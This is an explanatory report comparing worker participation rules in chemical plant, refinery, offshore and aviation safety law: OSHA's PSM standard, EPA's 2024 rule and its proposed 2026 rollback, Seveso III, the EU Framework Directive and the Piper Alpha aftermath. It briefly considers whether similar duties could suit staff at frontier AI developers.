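# Worker participation requirements in process safety and aviation safety rules

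## What does it mean for a safety rule to require worker participation?

Worker participation requirements legally oblige employers to involve their staff in keeping a dangerous operation safe. They apply to chemical plants, oil refineries and offshore oil and gas operators, and a narrower version built around reporting applies to airlines and aircraft manufacturers. The employer remains responsible for safety and almost always makes the final decision. The requirements govern what happens before that decision, such as who can read the hazard studies and whom the employer must consult.

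Worker participation entered United States law gradually. Stein (2026), writing for a workplace safety programme at UCLA, traces it to the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which gave workers or their representatives the right to walk round a site with government inspectors. In 1989 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published voluntary guidelines that encouraged employers to let workers shape safety programmes. A year later Congress required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to consult their workers.

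### Process safety and major accidents

Process safety is the prevention of rare, severe releases, fires and explosions in plants that handle dangerous substances. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) classes slips, trips, falls, burns and cuts as personal safety, and incidents that arise directly from the plant's operations, such as the escape of a toxic substance, as process safety. A process accident can kill many people at once, including people who live nearby, whereas a fall usually hurts only the person who falls.

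Low personal injury rates can hide poor process safety. On March 23, 2005, an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel to examine safety at its five US refineries, and a panel member summarised its findings for Congress. According to Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*, BP had reduced its personal injury rates and took the decline as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave the company a false sense of confidence. The panel did not investigate the cause of the Texas City accident, so this finding concerns how BP judged its risks at all five refineries.

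Cuts and sprains happen often enough that a manager can count them and see whether things are getting better. Explosions are too rare to track this way. A plant can go twenty years without one while its pipes corrode, with no change in its injury log. The panel warned that people become complacent in quiet years and "can forget to be afraid". Evidence that a plant is becoming more dangerous has to come from smaller signs, such as a near miss (an event that could have become an accident but did not) or an alarm that everyone has learned to ignore. The people who run the equipment tend to notice those signs first.

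The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III, defines a "major accident" as an occurrence such as a major emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments at a covered site, involves a dangerous substance and leads to serious danger to human health or the environment, whether immediate or delayed, inside the site or outside it. *Major accident hazards* (2022), a guide from the Institute for European Environmental Policy, calls the definition imprecise, which seems fair, since it doesn't quantify "serious danger". An annex to the directive gives a better sense of scale. The European Commission must be notified of a major accident if, among other triggers, it kills one person, puts six people on the site in hospital for at least 24 hours or does €2 million of damage there. An accident that forces people to evacuate or stay indoors also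 qualifies if the number of people multiplied by the number of hours reaches 500, for example when 200 residents have to stay indoors for two and a half hours.

The American rule for chemical plants, the process safety management (PSM) standard, uses the term "catastrophic release" instead. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines this as a major uncontrolled emission, fire or explosion that involves a highly hazardous chemical and presents serious danger to employees in the workplace. The definition does not mention neighbours, but a companion rule from the Environmental Protection Agency covers them.

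Both definitions are based on danger, so an accident can qualify without a death. In August 2012 a pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and a cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees before it caught fire. All 19 escaped. *The Importance of Worker Participation* is a digest from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations. It reports six people injured, which is serious but hardly catastrophic by the measure of personal safety, and says about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

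### What a safety management system contains

Companies handle these risks through a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's written policies and procedures for finding hazards, reducing risk and checking that the controls work. An SMS consists largely of documents, meetings and job assignments. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has required airlines to have one since 2018. When the FAA (2024) extended the requirement to charter and commuter airlines, air tour operators and certain aircraft manufacturers, it described an SMS as a structured and repeatable way to identify hazards proactively.

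The aviation rule, in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), requires four components. Safety policy is the written commitment, which an "accountable executive" who controls the money and the staff must sign. Safety risk management requires the company to describe its operation, look for hazards, judge how likely and how severe their effects would be, and design controls. Before introducing a control, the company must determine whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. For safety assurance, it then uses audits, investigations and employee reports to check whether the controls work, and returns to risk management if one does not. Safety promotion covers training and communication.

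Seveso III lists seven headings for a chemical site's safety management system (SMS), including management of change and planning for emergencies. The heading on organisation and personnel covers the involvement of employees and of subcontracted staff who matter for safety. Without such a provision, a head office could write most of an SMS without speaking to the workers who operate the plant.

### Five forms of involvement

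The law involves workers in five ways, and a single rule often combines several of them.

- Access to information lets workers read what the employer knows about the hazards. Under the PSM standard in eCFR, employees and their representatives can see a plant's hazard analyses.
- Consultation means asking workers for their views before a decision that the employer still makes. The PSM standard obliges employers to consult employees and their representatives on the conduct of those analyses.
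- A seat on the team puts someone who knows the work among the people who analyse a hazard or investigate an incident. Every PSM hazard analysis team must include at least one employee with experience of the specific process.
- A channel for reports lets workers raise a hazard on their own initiative. Under the aviation rule in eCFR, airlines must run a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without concern of reprisal.
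- Stop-work authority is a worker's right to halt a task or process, or to call for its halt, because of danger. California's refinery rule, as Stein describes it, requires employers to plan how employees will take part in stop-work procedures.

An employee representative is someone workers choose, often through a union, to speak for them. A process hazard analysis is a structured team study of what could go wrong in a process and what would prevent it. In the What-If method, one of several that the PSM standard allows, the team goes through the equipment and asks questions such as "What if this valve sticks shut while the pump is running?" The team writes down the likely consequence and the existing safeguards, and recommends a change where the safeguards look inadequate.

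The forms of participation take very different amounts of control away from the employer. Access to information takes almost none, but the other forms would mean little without it, because a worker who has never seen the piping diagrams can add little to a discussion of them. A seat on the team gives its holder a say in the recommendations, but the PSM standard does not give workers the right to choose who fills it, so management can give it to an engineer.

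Consultation is harder to define. In 1992 an official of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union wrote to OSHA about a workplace where management had ordered its top operators to write step-by-step procedures for their units and, in some cases, had threatened those who questioned the order with discipline, up to dismissal. The operators were participating in the sense that their knowledge was going into the safety paperwork. In its reply, OSHA (1993) described the purpose of the rule as a "cooperative participatory environment", with information flowing from management to employees and back, and added that the employer must actively consider how its staff should take part. The letter did not settle whether the threats broke the rule. An employer that asks for workers' views, listens and then carries out its original plan would seem to have complied.

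Stop-work authority is the only one of the five that lets a worker's judgement temporarily override the employer's. The federal PSM standard does not grant it. Employers must assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators, but this covers only emergencies described in the written procedures, and gives no right to an operator who simply thinks something looks wrong. After a heat exchanger rupture killed seven employees at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in 2010, the CSB urged Washington State to give elected worker representatives a role "that goes beyond consultation". The representatives would also have authority to stop work they see as unsafe until the regulator intervenes, so a manager could not simply order a restart.

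### Why lawmakers require it

Safety rules require worker participation partly because operators see things that managers and engineers miss. Drawings and procedures describe the plant as it was designed, and the plant may have changed since. OSHA's nonbinding *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management* recommends hazard teams that know "how the work is actually performed". The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body that the CSB quotes, goes further and says workers may be the only source of some kinds of knowledge. Holmstrom, a CSB official, said in a National Academies volume that workers know about past incidents and which procedures work.

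For example, during a 2006 review of a hazard analysis at the Anacortes refinery, workers noted 31 near misses in one unit over the previous five years. The explanations included too many outside tasks for operators and constant rotation of staff between the field and the control room, which a piping diagram would not have shown.

A sensible company should draw on its workers' knowledge without a law requiring it, and most executives seem to agree in principle. In a 2018 DuPont Sustainable Solutions survey of executives in high-hazard industries, which the CSB cites, 88 percent felt that workforce engagement was important to managing risk, but only 35 percent considered it a strong component in practice. Executives' opinions are weak evidence about what happens on the plant floor, but people do not often understate how well their own companies are doing, and the gap is wide.

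The other reason is that workers may keep quiet about hazards. An operator who reports a corroded pipe may in effect be asking the boss to shut down a profitable unit, and the same boss decides on shifts and promotions. ANSI/AIHA Z10, a US standard for safety management, lists reprisals by supervisors or fellow workers among the barriers to participation, along with a lack of response. At the Sierra Chemical explosives plant in Nevada, where two explosions killed four workers in 1998, the CSB found that workers did raise problems when asked to, but the supervisor treated them as production issues and nobody acted. Under those conditions, workers can stop reporting problems even if nobody threatens them.

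These reasons call for different forms of involvement. Consulting workers and giving them seats on teams addresses missing knowledge. Workers who stay silent need a protected channel for reporting problems, since a company with excellent hazard teams may still never hear about a supervisor who signs off inspections that did not happen. Stein also mentions that workers take a safety programme more seriously if they helped to design it, which is a good reason for an employer to involve them but a weaker reason to require it by law.

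### Being heard and being protected

Only the recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it, while an anonymous report names nobody. The recipient of a confidential report can call the writer to ask which valve was involved and on which shift, and can later tell them what came of the report. This is usually impossible with an anonymous report unless the channel allows replies, so a vague one may not lead to any action. Anonymous reporters don't have to trust anyone to keep their names secret, although in a crew of four the details may identify them anyway.

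The American aviation rule requires a confidential reporting system that employees can use "without concern of reprisal for reporting". This protects the act of reporting but does not excuse what the report describes, and the same rule requires each company to write down which behaviour it will discipline.

Whistleblower protection is separate from a participation requirement. It forbids an employer to retaliate against a worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger, and gives the worker a remedy. Suppose an operator tells a regulator that a relief valve is stuck, and the plant fires her. Whistleblower law may let her bring a claim, and if she wins she may recover her job or her lost pay. The valve may still be stuck, because the law protects her employment but does not require anyone to listen to what she said.

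A participation duty applies earlier than whistleblower protection and binds the employer whether or not anyone has complained. Under OSHA's process safety management (PSM) standard, a plant must consult its workers, address a hazard team's findings promptly and document how it resolved each recommendation. OSHA can enforce these requirements even if nobody has suffered retaliation. But a worker whom the company consults and later punishes needs whistleblower law or a union contract to get a remedy.

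The two reasons behind these chemical and aviation rules might also apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though none of the rules was written with them in mind. Researchers and engineers at an AI lab may notice problems with a model that executives and outside officials do not, and they too depend on an employer for their pay. It is an open question whether similar duties could give them a formal channel for safety concerns and, if so, which of the five forms would suit their work. Chemical law starts from a list of substances with threshold quantities, and from operators who stand next to the equipment. An AI law would need its own trigger, and it would have to decide who at a lab is in the operator's position.

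## What must US chemical plants do to involve their workers?

The main US rule on involving workers in chemical safety is the process safety management (PSM) standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, which OSHA enforces. Under its paragraph on employee participation, employers must write a plan for involving workers, consult them, and give them access to safety information. Other parts of the standard add duties on training, changes to the plant, and accident investigations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect the surrounding community, and California and Washington State have their own rules for refineries.

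The PSM standard applies to individual processes rather than whole companies. A process is covered if it involves a listed chemical at or above a set quantity, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia or 100 pounds of phosgene, a poisonous gas. Most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or highly flammable liquid in one place are also covered. Retail facilities, oil and gas drilling, and remote sites with no permanent staff are exempt, so a refinery operator has rights under the standard that a drilling crew does not. An employer can also avoid the standard by keeping less than the threshold quantity on site. OSHA's guidelines suggest this to small businesses because a smaller stock limits the size of an accident, but workers would lose their right to consultation and the standard's other protections.

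### The three clauses on employee participation

Clause (c)(1) requires employers to develop a written plan of action for employee participation but leaves its contents to them. They do not have to hold a minimum number of meetings, set up a committee or announce that the plan exists. OSHA's nonbinding guidelines suggest a joint committee of employees and managers for plants that have no safety programme yet, and let other employers adapt their existing arrangements.

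Clause (c)(2) requires employers to consult employees and their representatives on "the conduct and development" of process hazard analyses, and on the development of the standard's other elements, which include operating procedures, training, contractor safety, equipment maintenance, management of change, incident investigation, emergency planning and compliance audits. The duty therefore covers nearly everything the plant does to prevent a major release, at least when the employer is designing its programme.

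The standard does not define "representatives" or set out how workers choose them. At a plant with a union, it is usually obvious who they are. Without a union, the employer could presumably consult a few operators directly, and the clause does not specify how many or which ones.

Clause (c)(3) gives employees and their representatives access to the hazard analyses and to all other information that the standard requires the employer to develop. This includes the piping and instrument diagrams, the design of the pressure-relief system, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and an evaluation of what happens when the process goes outside those limits. It also includes incident reports and the results of compliance audits, so workers can read the company's conclusions about its own failings. The clause sets no deadline for providing access and does not mention copies.

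Most of these requirements come from Congress. In its reply to the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers official, OSHA (1993) explained that the consultation clause uses language from the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and that the access clause follows what the Amendments prescribe. OSHA added the written plan because it thought the Amendments also obliged an employer to "carefully consider and structure" how it involves workers, and it wanted to make sure that employers did so. OSHA's letters cannot create obligations, but the plan requirement is in the regulation itself, so it binds employers even if they disagree with OSHA's interpretation. If a future administration wanted to cut back the regulation's participation paragraph, OSHA could probably remove the plan through its own rulemaking, but dropping consultation would conflict with the statute.

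The standard's consultation clause may be narrower than the statute behind it. According to OSHA's guidelines, section 304 of the Amendments requires employers to consult on both the development and the implementation of the programme's elements. Clause (c)(2) covers the conduct of hazard analyses, but only the development of the other elements. On a strict reading, a plant would have to consult its mechanics when it writes its inspection procedures, but not when it later decides to postpone an inspection. OSHA may not read the clause so strictly, but an employer who wanted to do the minimum could.

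### Trade secrets

Chemical companies have an interest in secrecy, since a catalyst recipe or a reaction temperature can be very valuable to a competitor. Paragraph (p) of the PSM standard addresses this by treating people differently according to their role.

The employer must give people who work on the safety programme all the information they need, including trade secrets such as a product's recipe. This applies to anyone who helps with a hazard analysis, writes operating procedures, investigates an incident, plans for emergencies or audits compliance. The employer may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

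Other employees and their representatives also have a right to trade-secret information in the hazard analyses and related documents. Their access is subject to the procedures in OSHA's separate hazard communication rule, so it has more conditions than a team member's. An employer can't refuse to show workers a hazard analysis simply because part of it is secret. This protection is important because almost any document about a chemical process contains something commercially sensitive, and a general exemption for trade secrets would have left workers with little to see under clause (c)(3).

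### Duties elsewhere in the standard

Several other paragraphs bring workers in at particular moments, with different degrees of influence.

- **Hazard analysis.** Besides the employee with experience of the process, the team needs someone who knows the method of analysis. The employer must tell the operating and maintenance staff concerned what it will do in response.
- **Refresher training.** Operators must have it at least every three years. The employer sets the frequency "in consultation with" the operators themselves, who know which procedures people forget.
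- **Changes to the process.** Before start-up, the employer must inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contract employees whose tasks a change will affect. This is a duty to tell them, and it does not oblige the employer to ask whether the change is a good idea.
- **Contractors.** A contract employer must advise the plant of any hazards that its work creates or that it finds along the way.
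- **Incident investigation.** The employer must start investigating within 48 hours of a catastrophic release or an event that could reasonably have led to one. It must then go over the report with everyone whose job is relevant to the findings, including contract employees.

The team that investigates an incident must include at least one person who knows the process, and a contract employee if the incident involved a contractor's work. The person who knows the process can be an engineer or a manager, so the team does not have to include any of the plant's own operators. After a fire during contract welding, for example, the plant would have to include a worker from the welding company but not the operator who was running the unit. Contract workers need this protection because they take many of the risks of maintenance and have little standing with the plant's managers. But the rule could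 easily have required an operator as well, since the person in the control room usually has evidence that nobody else has.

An operator who loses her job after criticising management in one of these settings would have to rely on a union contract or on section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the anti-retaliation provision that OSHA enforces separately from the PSM standard.

### One hazard analysis from start to finish

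These duties give workers influence each time a plant analyzes its hazards. OSHA required plants to finish their initial hazard analyses by May 26, 1997, and to update each one at least every five years. For example, if a refinery finished the analysis of a unit that uses hydrogen to strip sulphur from diesel on the last day, and has taken the full five years for each update, its sixth update is due in May 2027.

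Before the study begins, the employer must consult workers about how to conduct it. Suppose the union wants a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which the team goes through the unit section by section and works out what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature departed from its intended value. Management prefers a checklist. OSHA's guidelines support the union's choice if the unit has changed a lot, since a checklist can miss recent changes. But the guidelines are not binding, and the standard allows either method as long as it is appropriate to the process. The union can object to the checklist but cannot veto it, though it could complain to OSHA if it thought the method plainly unsuitable.

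The employer must also have complete written information about the process before the analysis starts, and the workers can read it. An operator reading it then might notice that the piping diagram leaves out a bypass line that maintenance fitted two years ago. Correcting the diagram could matter more than anything the operator says later, because the team will rely on it throughout the analysis.

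Next the employer picks the team. The union may want a shift operator with fifteen years on the unit, while management prefers a recently promoted supervisor who still counts as an employee with experience of the process, and either choice seems to satisfy the standard. OSHA's guidelines allow teams of as few as two people and let some members take part for only a limited time, so one operator can be the only member from the shift crews.

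During the sessions, the team must consider past incidents that could have been catastrophic, human factors, and the consequences if the safeguards fail. The operator mentions that the high-level alarm on one vessel goes off several times a shift and that the crew now silences it without looking. An engineer who saw the alarm on a drawing might count it as a safeguard. The team recommends an automatic trip that cuts off the feed when the level gets too high. The standard would not have settled a disagreement among the members, because it has no voting rule and gives no right to record a dissent. The guidelines ask only that the leader be impartial and able to bring the team to a consensus.

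The recommendation then goes to management, and the employer has the most freedom at this stage. The employer must address the team's findings promptly, resolve each recommendation in a timely manner, document the resolution and write a schedule for any action. But it can resolve a recommendation without accepting it. For example, management might decide that the trip would cause too many unnecessary shutdowns, and adjust the alarm and rewrite the procedure instead. EPA's parallel rule has had provisions on documenting "declined recommendations", so regulators expect employers to reject some.

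It is unclear whether the refinery must consult its workers when it decides whether to accept the team's recommendations. A union could argue that resolving the recommendations is part of conducting the analysis, which clause (c)(2) covers. The employer could reply that the analysis ended when the team delivered its findings. The standard's wording fits both readings. The ambiguity matters because a plant can run an excellent study and then reject its most important recommendation.

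If management adopts the alarm and the new procedure, it must tell the affected operators and maintenance staff and train them before the changed equipment starts up. It must keep the analysis and the record of how it resolved the recommendation for as long as the process exists. An operator who thinks the fix is inadequate can read that record and take the matter to the union or OSHA, but the standard provides no right of appeal within the company. The next team will see the same record when it updates the analysis, which may not happen until 2032.

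### What inspectors can check

Much of the PSM standard requires documents that an inspector can check. These include the participation plan, the hazard analysis, the schedule for acting on its recommendations, and the training records, which must identify each employee, give the date and show how the employer confirmed that the employee understood the training. The standard does not require employers to record consultation, so an inspector would have to interview operators and compare their accounts with the plan to find out whether the plant consulted them.

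OSHA's advisory work has a similar emphasis. Its *Consultation Policies and Procedures Manual* (2023) governs a programme, separate from enforcement, in which experts visit and advise employers. This "consultation" is unrelated to the employer's duty to consult workers. For PSM plants, the manual includes an evaluation worksheet and five optional tables, which cover the chemicals on site, relief systems, the employer's schedule for carrying out hazard analysis recommendations, equipment inspection records and worker training. Employers have to document all of these. The worksheet may well cover consultation with workers too, but none of the tables does. The visit ends with a conference in which the adviser goes over the hazards with the employer and an employee representative, together or separately. A worker could use it to say that the consultation described in the plan never took place.

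Every three years, employers must also certify that they have evaluated their own compliance. The audit needs only one person who knows the process, and that person can be a manager at the same plant. Under these rules, a small number of citations for poor worker participation would be weak evidence that employers consult workers well, because a failure to consult is much harder to prove than a missing document.

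### What EPA added in 2024

EPA regulates many of the same plants through its Risk Management Program, which aims to protect the public and the environment. The program sorts processes into levels, and Program 3, whose requirements are modelled on the PSM standard, has required worker participation since 1996. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency copied OSHA's paragraph that year, changing only "employer" to "owner or operator".

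In 2024 EPA amended 40 CFR 68.83, keeping the three original duties and adding several more. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024) reproduces the amended text.

The most useful addition may be the requirement that owners consult employees who know the process, and their representatives, on "addressing, correcting, resolving, documenting, and implementing" the recommendations of hazard analyses, compliance audits and incident investigations. In the refinery example, management could still reject the trip, but it would have to consult the operators who silence the alarm before deciding to adjust it instead.

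EPA's 2024 rule also introduced a form of stop-work authority. Workers who know the process may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit partially or completely shut it down, based on the potential for a catastrophic release. The qualified operator in charge may then do so, but must follow procedures written by the employer. The law firm Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* describes the provision as one that empowered frontline workers to halt operations when they identified imminent hazards. However, a maintenance worker who sees a leaking flange can only recommend a shutdown, not order one. The section also doesn't specify who may restart the unit, so a manager could presumably overrule the operator an hour later. The provision still has some value because the operator can stop the unit without first asking a manager.

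The third major addition requires owners to set up a process for employees and their representatives to report unaddressed hazards that could lead to a catastrophic release, accidents that the owner failed to report, and any other breach of the programme. They can report to the owner, EPA or both, anonymously or by name. The owner must keep a record of each report it receives for three years. But the text sets no deadline for the owner to reply, states no duty to investigate, and includes no protection for workers who give their names.

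Owners must also send an annual notice telling employees how to see the participation plan, and train workers and managers on it as often as necessary. A separate section extended the written plan, the notice, the reporting channel and access to hazard reviews to Program 2, a level with lighter requirements. Plants have until May 10, 2027 to comply with these 2024 provisions, according to the regulation quoted in *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

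### EPA's proposal to withdraw most of it

EPA has revised the Risk Management Program under each recent administration, tightening it in 2017, loosening it in 2019 and tightening it again in 2024. On February 24, 2026, the agency proposed removing most of the 2024 changes, including the larger additions on worker participation. The table compares the versions for Program 3 processes.

| Duty | OSHA's PSM standard | EPA's 2024 rule | EPA's 2026 proposal |
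|---|---|---|---|
| Written participation plan | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Annual notice about the plan | No | Yes | Keep |
| Training on the plan | No | Yes | Drop |
| Consultation on hazard analyses | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Consultation on resolving recommendations | Not explicit | Yes | Drop |
| Authority to recommend or carry out a shutdown | Emergency shutdown procedures only | Yes | Drop |
| Channel for reporting unaddressed hazards | No | Yes | Drop |
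| Access to hazard analyses | Yes | Yes | Keep |

EPA's main argument is that protecting workers is OSHA's job. It has held since 1993 that worker participation falls mainly within OSHA's area, and since 1996 that its rule should match the PSM standard so that a plant can run a single prevention programme. The argument has some merit, because a plant that must follow different rules from two agencies may end up writing two sets of procedures for the same unit without making anyone safer. But EPA makes an exception for the annual notice because the burden is so small, even though OSHA does not require one. That suggests each duty should be judged on whether it is worth the burden.

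A participation duty protects people living near a plant as well as its workers, which the argument also overlooks. When a refinery pipe fails, the vapour can drift over the fence, as it did at Richmond in 2012, so neighbours are safer if operators can get their recommendations taken seriously. Protecting those neighbours is part of EPA's job. Stein adds that EPA originally justified involving employees with research on protecting both plants and the communities around them.

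EPA considers the reporting channel redundant because workers have always been able to report violations through the agency's website, and owners already had to correct their risk management plans within six months of a reportable accident. The 2024 rule was partly a response to an analysis, submitted at a 2021 listening session, which found that owners had reported 6.7 percent of accidents late. EPA would have a good case if late reports were the only problem, but the channel also covers hazards that have not yet caused an accident, and a report to the plant can reach someone able to fix the problem that day. A federal website is a poor substitute, although a worker who distrusts the plant might well prefer it.

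The agency's third argument is that it should remove burdens where no specific data show that the requirements have reduced accidents or would do so. According to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, a law firm's summary, EPA considers that these participation duties create administrative work without a matching safety benefit. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that the agency also points to a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the new rule. This drop of about 45 percent makes it harder to claim that the older programme was failing, but the figures don't show what caused it or whether better consultation would have prevented some of the remaining 81 accidents.

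No plant has yet had to comply with the 2024 additions, so they could not have produced accident data. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as plants that adopted similar practices voluntarily or under state law. For independent audits, another part of the 2024 rule, EPA has suggested requiring them only at sites with two reportable accidents in five years, collecting data for ten years, and then letting the requirement expire unless the results justify it. A similar trial would also suit consultation on recommendations and would answer the agency's objection.

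EPA estimates that the change to the employee participation plan would save industry about $11 million a year, less than 5 percent of the roughly $235 million to $240 million it expects the whole proposal to save. Most of the total comes from dropping a requirement to adopt safer technology. Stein associates the 2024 rule with more than 10,000 facilities, so the $11 million averages about $1,000 a year for each, though the cost would surely vary a lot between a refinery and a small warehouse. Cost alone seems a weak reason to drop the duties, and the argument for one consistent rule is stronger.

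The public had until April 10, 2026 to comment. In January, an earlier edition of Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reported that EPA expected to publish a final rule late in the year, and Stein still described the change as a proposal in August. EPA had apparently not issued a final rule by early December 2026. The 2024 text remains law, but plants do not have to follow its new participation provisions yet. They will have to comply by May 10, 2027 unless EPA finalizes its proposal first, in which case most of those provisions will never take effect.

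### Refinery rules in California and Washington

States can require more of employers than OSHA does, and California did so for its oil refineries in 2017. According to Stein's summary of the rule, each refinery must keep a written plan for involving employees throughout its safety management. The plan must cover the analysis of hazards and their controls, changes to the process and the organisation, access to documents, and stop-work procedures.

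California's rule goes further than the federal requirements by making refineries plan how employees will take part in managing organisational changes such as staffing cuts. The federal requirements on management of change cover chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but do not mention staffing. A refinery could cut a shift crew from six operators to four without triggering them, unless it also changed a procedure. Staffing often affects whether anyone has time to answer an alarm, and workers at Anacortes blamed some of their near misses on problems of this kind.

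California's stop-work procedures also go beyond the federal standard. The state adopted its rule in 2017, so its refineries could provide some of the evidence that EPA finds missing.

Washington State also has its own refinery rule. After the Anacortes deaths, the CSB recommended that the state provide for elected representatives with the authority to stop work. EPA's 2024 rule has no equivalent and gives shutdown authority to the operator in charge, under procedures that the employer writes.

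## What does European law on major accidents ask of employers?

Seveso III, the main European law on chemical accidents, is named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. It is a directive, so it binds governments rather than companies. Each member state had to write it into national law by 31 May 2015, and employers' enforceable duties are in those national laws. The directive applies to whole sites where dangerous substances are present above set quantities. It exempts military sites, radiation hazards, transport outside the site, most mining, and offshore oil and gas.

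A site belongs to the lower or upper tier depending on how much of a dangerous substance it holds. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) records 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43 percent of them upper-tier. Every operator must notify the authorities and write a major-accident prevention policy. Upper-tier operators must also write an internal emergency plan and a safety report demonstrating that they have identified possible accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them. If an operator's precautions are seriously deficient, the authorities must ban use of the site or the part concerned. Nine countries did so between 2019 and 2022, at a total of 67 sites.

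### The two provisions on workers

Article 12(4) of Seveso III requires member states to ensure that operators draw up their internal emergency plans "in consultation with the personnel working inside the establishment", including "long-term relevant subcontracted personnel". Only upper-tier operators have to write an internal plan, so the duty doesn't apply to the 57 percent of sites that are in the lower tier.

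The internal plan covers matters such as who can trigger the emergency procedures and how people on site receive a warning. Workers can improve it by pointing out, for example, that the assembly point is downwind of the tank most likely to leak, or that nobody can hear the siren inside the compressor house. The operator must review and test the plan at least every three years, but the consultation clause mentions only drawing it up. A country could read the clause as covering revisions too, which would make sense because people learn most about an emergency plan by testing it.

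The other provision, Annex III(b)(i), deals with prevention and brings employees and safety-relevant subcontracted staff into a site's safety management system (SMS). Upper-tier operators must have an SMS that follows the annex and must show in their safety report that it is in operation. Lower-tier operators can instead carry out their prevention policy by "other appropriate means", as long as they take the annex's principles into account. A warehouse with 15 tonnes of chlorine could presumably do this with a short written policy and a monthly meeting.

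"Involvement" could mean anything from a seat on the team that identifies hazards to a suggestion box. Neither provision specifies what form participation should take, how workers choose their representatives or whether the employer must reply to what they say. Seveso III does not require operators to consult workers on the prevention policy or the safety report, and it does not provide for stop-work authority or a confidential channel for reporting hazards. Annex III requires procedures for reporting near misses, particularly when a protective measure has failed, but it does not require protection for the people who report them. Workers have the same right as nearby residents to complain to the authorities, who must investigate serious complaints as soon as possible.

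The public has stronger rights than an operator's staff in one respect. Before an authority decides on a new site or certain major modifications, the public can comment, and the authority must afterwards explain how it took the comments into account. The directive does not require an operator to give its staff such an explanation when it consults them on the emergency plan.

It is also hard to know how well operators comply. The Commission's report includes figures on inspections, public information and external emergency plans, which authorities write for the area outside the site. For example, 21 percent of external plans had not been tested in the previous three years. The report gives no figure for consultation with staff on internal plans, so an operator that skipped it would not show up in the European statistics.

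### The general duty to consult

Most of what Seveso III omits comes from a general workplace safety law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), usually called the Framework Directive. It applies to nearly all employers, public and private. Chemical sites in both Seveso III tiers must follow it, as must sites that hold too little dangerous material to fall under Seveso III.

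Article 11 requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on all questions of safety and health at work, and to let them join the discussions and make proposals. Employers must also either let workers or representatives with specific responsibility for safety take part "in a balanced way" or consult them "in advance and in good time" on several subjects, including any measure that may substantially affect safety and health. Another article requires consultation on the planning and introduction of new technologies.

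The refinery dispute over a high-level alarm shows how broad the duty to consult is. It is unclear whether the US PSM standard requires management to consult workers before it rejects the automatic trip and adjusts the alarm instead. Under Article 11, the new alarm setting would presumably count as a measure that substantially affects safety, so management would have to consult the safety representatives before deciding, though it could still choose the alarm.

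The Framework Directive also gives representatives training, paid time off for their work, and access to the employer's risk assessment. The employer must not put them at a disadvantage because of this work. Workers and their representatives can appeal to the national safety authority if they think the employer's measures are inadequate, and representatives must have the chance to speak to inspectors during a visit. The right of appeal is probably the most valuable of these protections because it covers the quality of the employer's decision as well as the procedure. The directive lets each country decide what the authority must do with an appeal.

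Article 8 comes closest to stop-work authority. Workers who leave their posts because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger" must not suffer for it. If the danger is serious and imminent and they cannot reach their supervisor, they may also take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others. This would cover an operator who smells gas, cannot reach a supervisor and shuts a valve, but not one who thinks a corroded pipe will fail next year and wants the unit stopped now. The warning signs of a process accident often point to a danger that is not yet imminent.

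The Framework Directive has two other limits. It covers the safety of workers, so an employer could argue that the duty to consult does not extend to a release likely to harm only the neighbours. Such releases are rare, because staff are usually closest to the leak. The larger limit is that most of Article 11 applies "in accordance with national laws and/or practices", and the directive does not define "balanced participation". A country can have workers elect their representatives or let unions appoint them. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, describes these provisions as minimum prescriptions, so how much say workers get depends heavily on the country. Britain and France both wrote more detailed rules after disasters.

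### Elected representatives on British offshore platforms

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform about 110 miles from Aberdeen. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha Case History*, 165 of the 226 people on board died, as did two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. An MP told the House of Commons that Cullen believed night staff had caused a gas leak by restarting a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing (Hansard, 1990).

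The government introduced safety representatives for offshore workers before Cullen's inquiry reported. Hansard (1989) records that the energy secretary presented the new rules to Parliament in June 1989 and said they covered every offshore worker, including contractors' employees. The rules took effect that September. Cullen's report, published on November 12, 1990, made 106 recommendations, which the government accepted immediately, according to Barrell (1992). *Play your part!*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes one recommendation that regulators, operators and contractors should encourage the workforce's involvement in safety.

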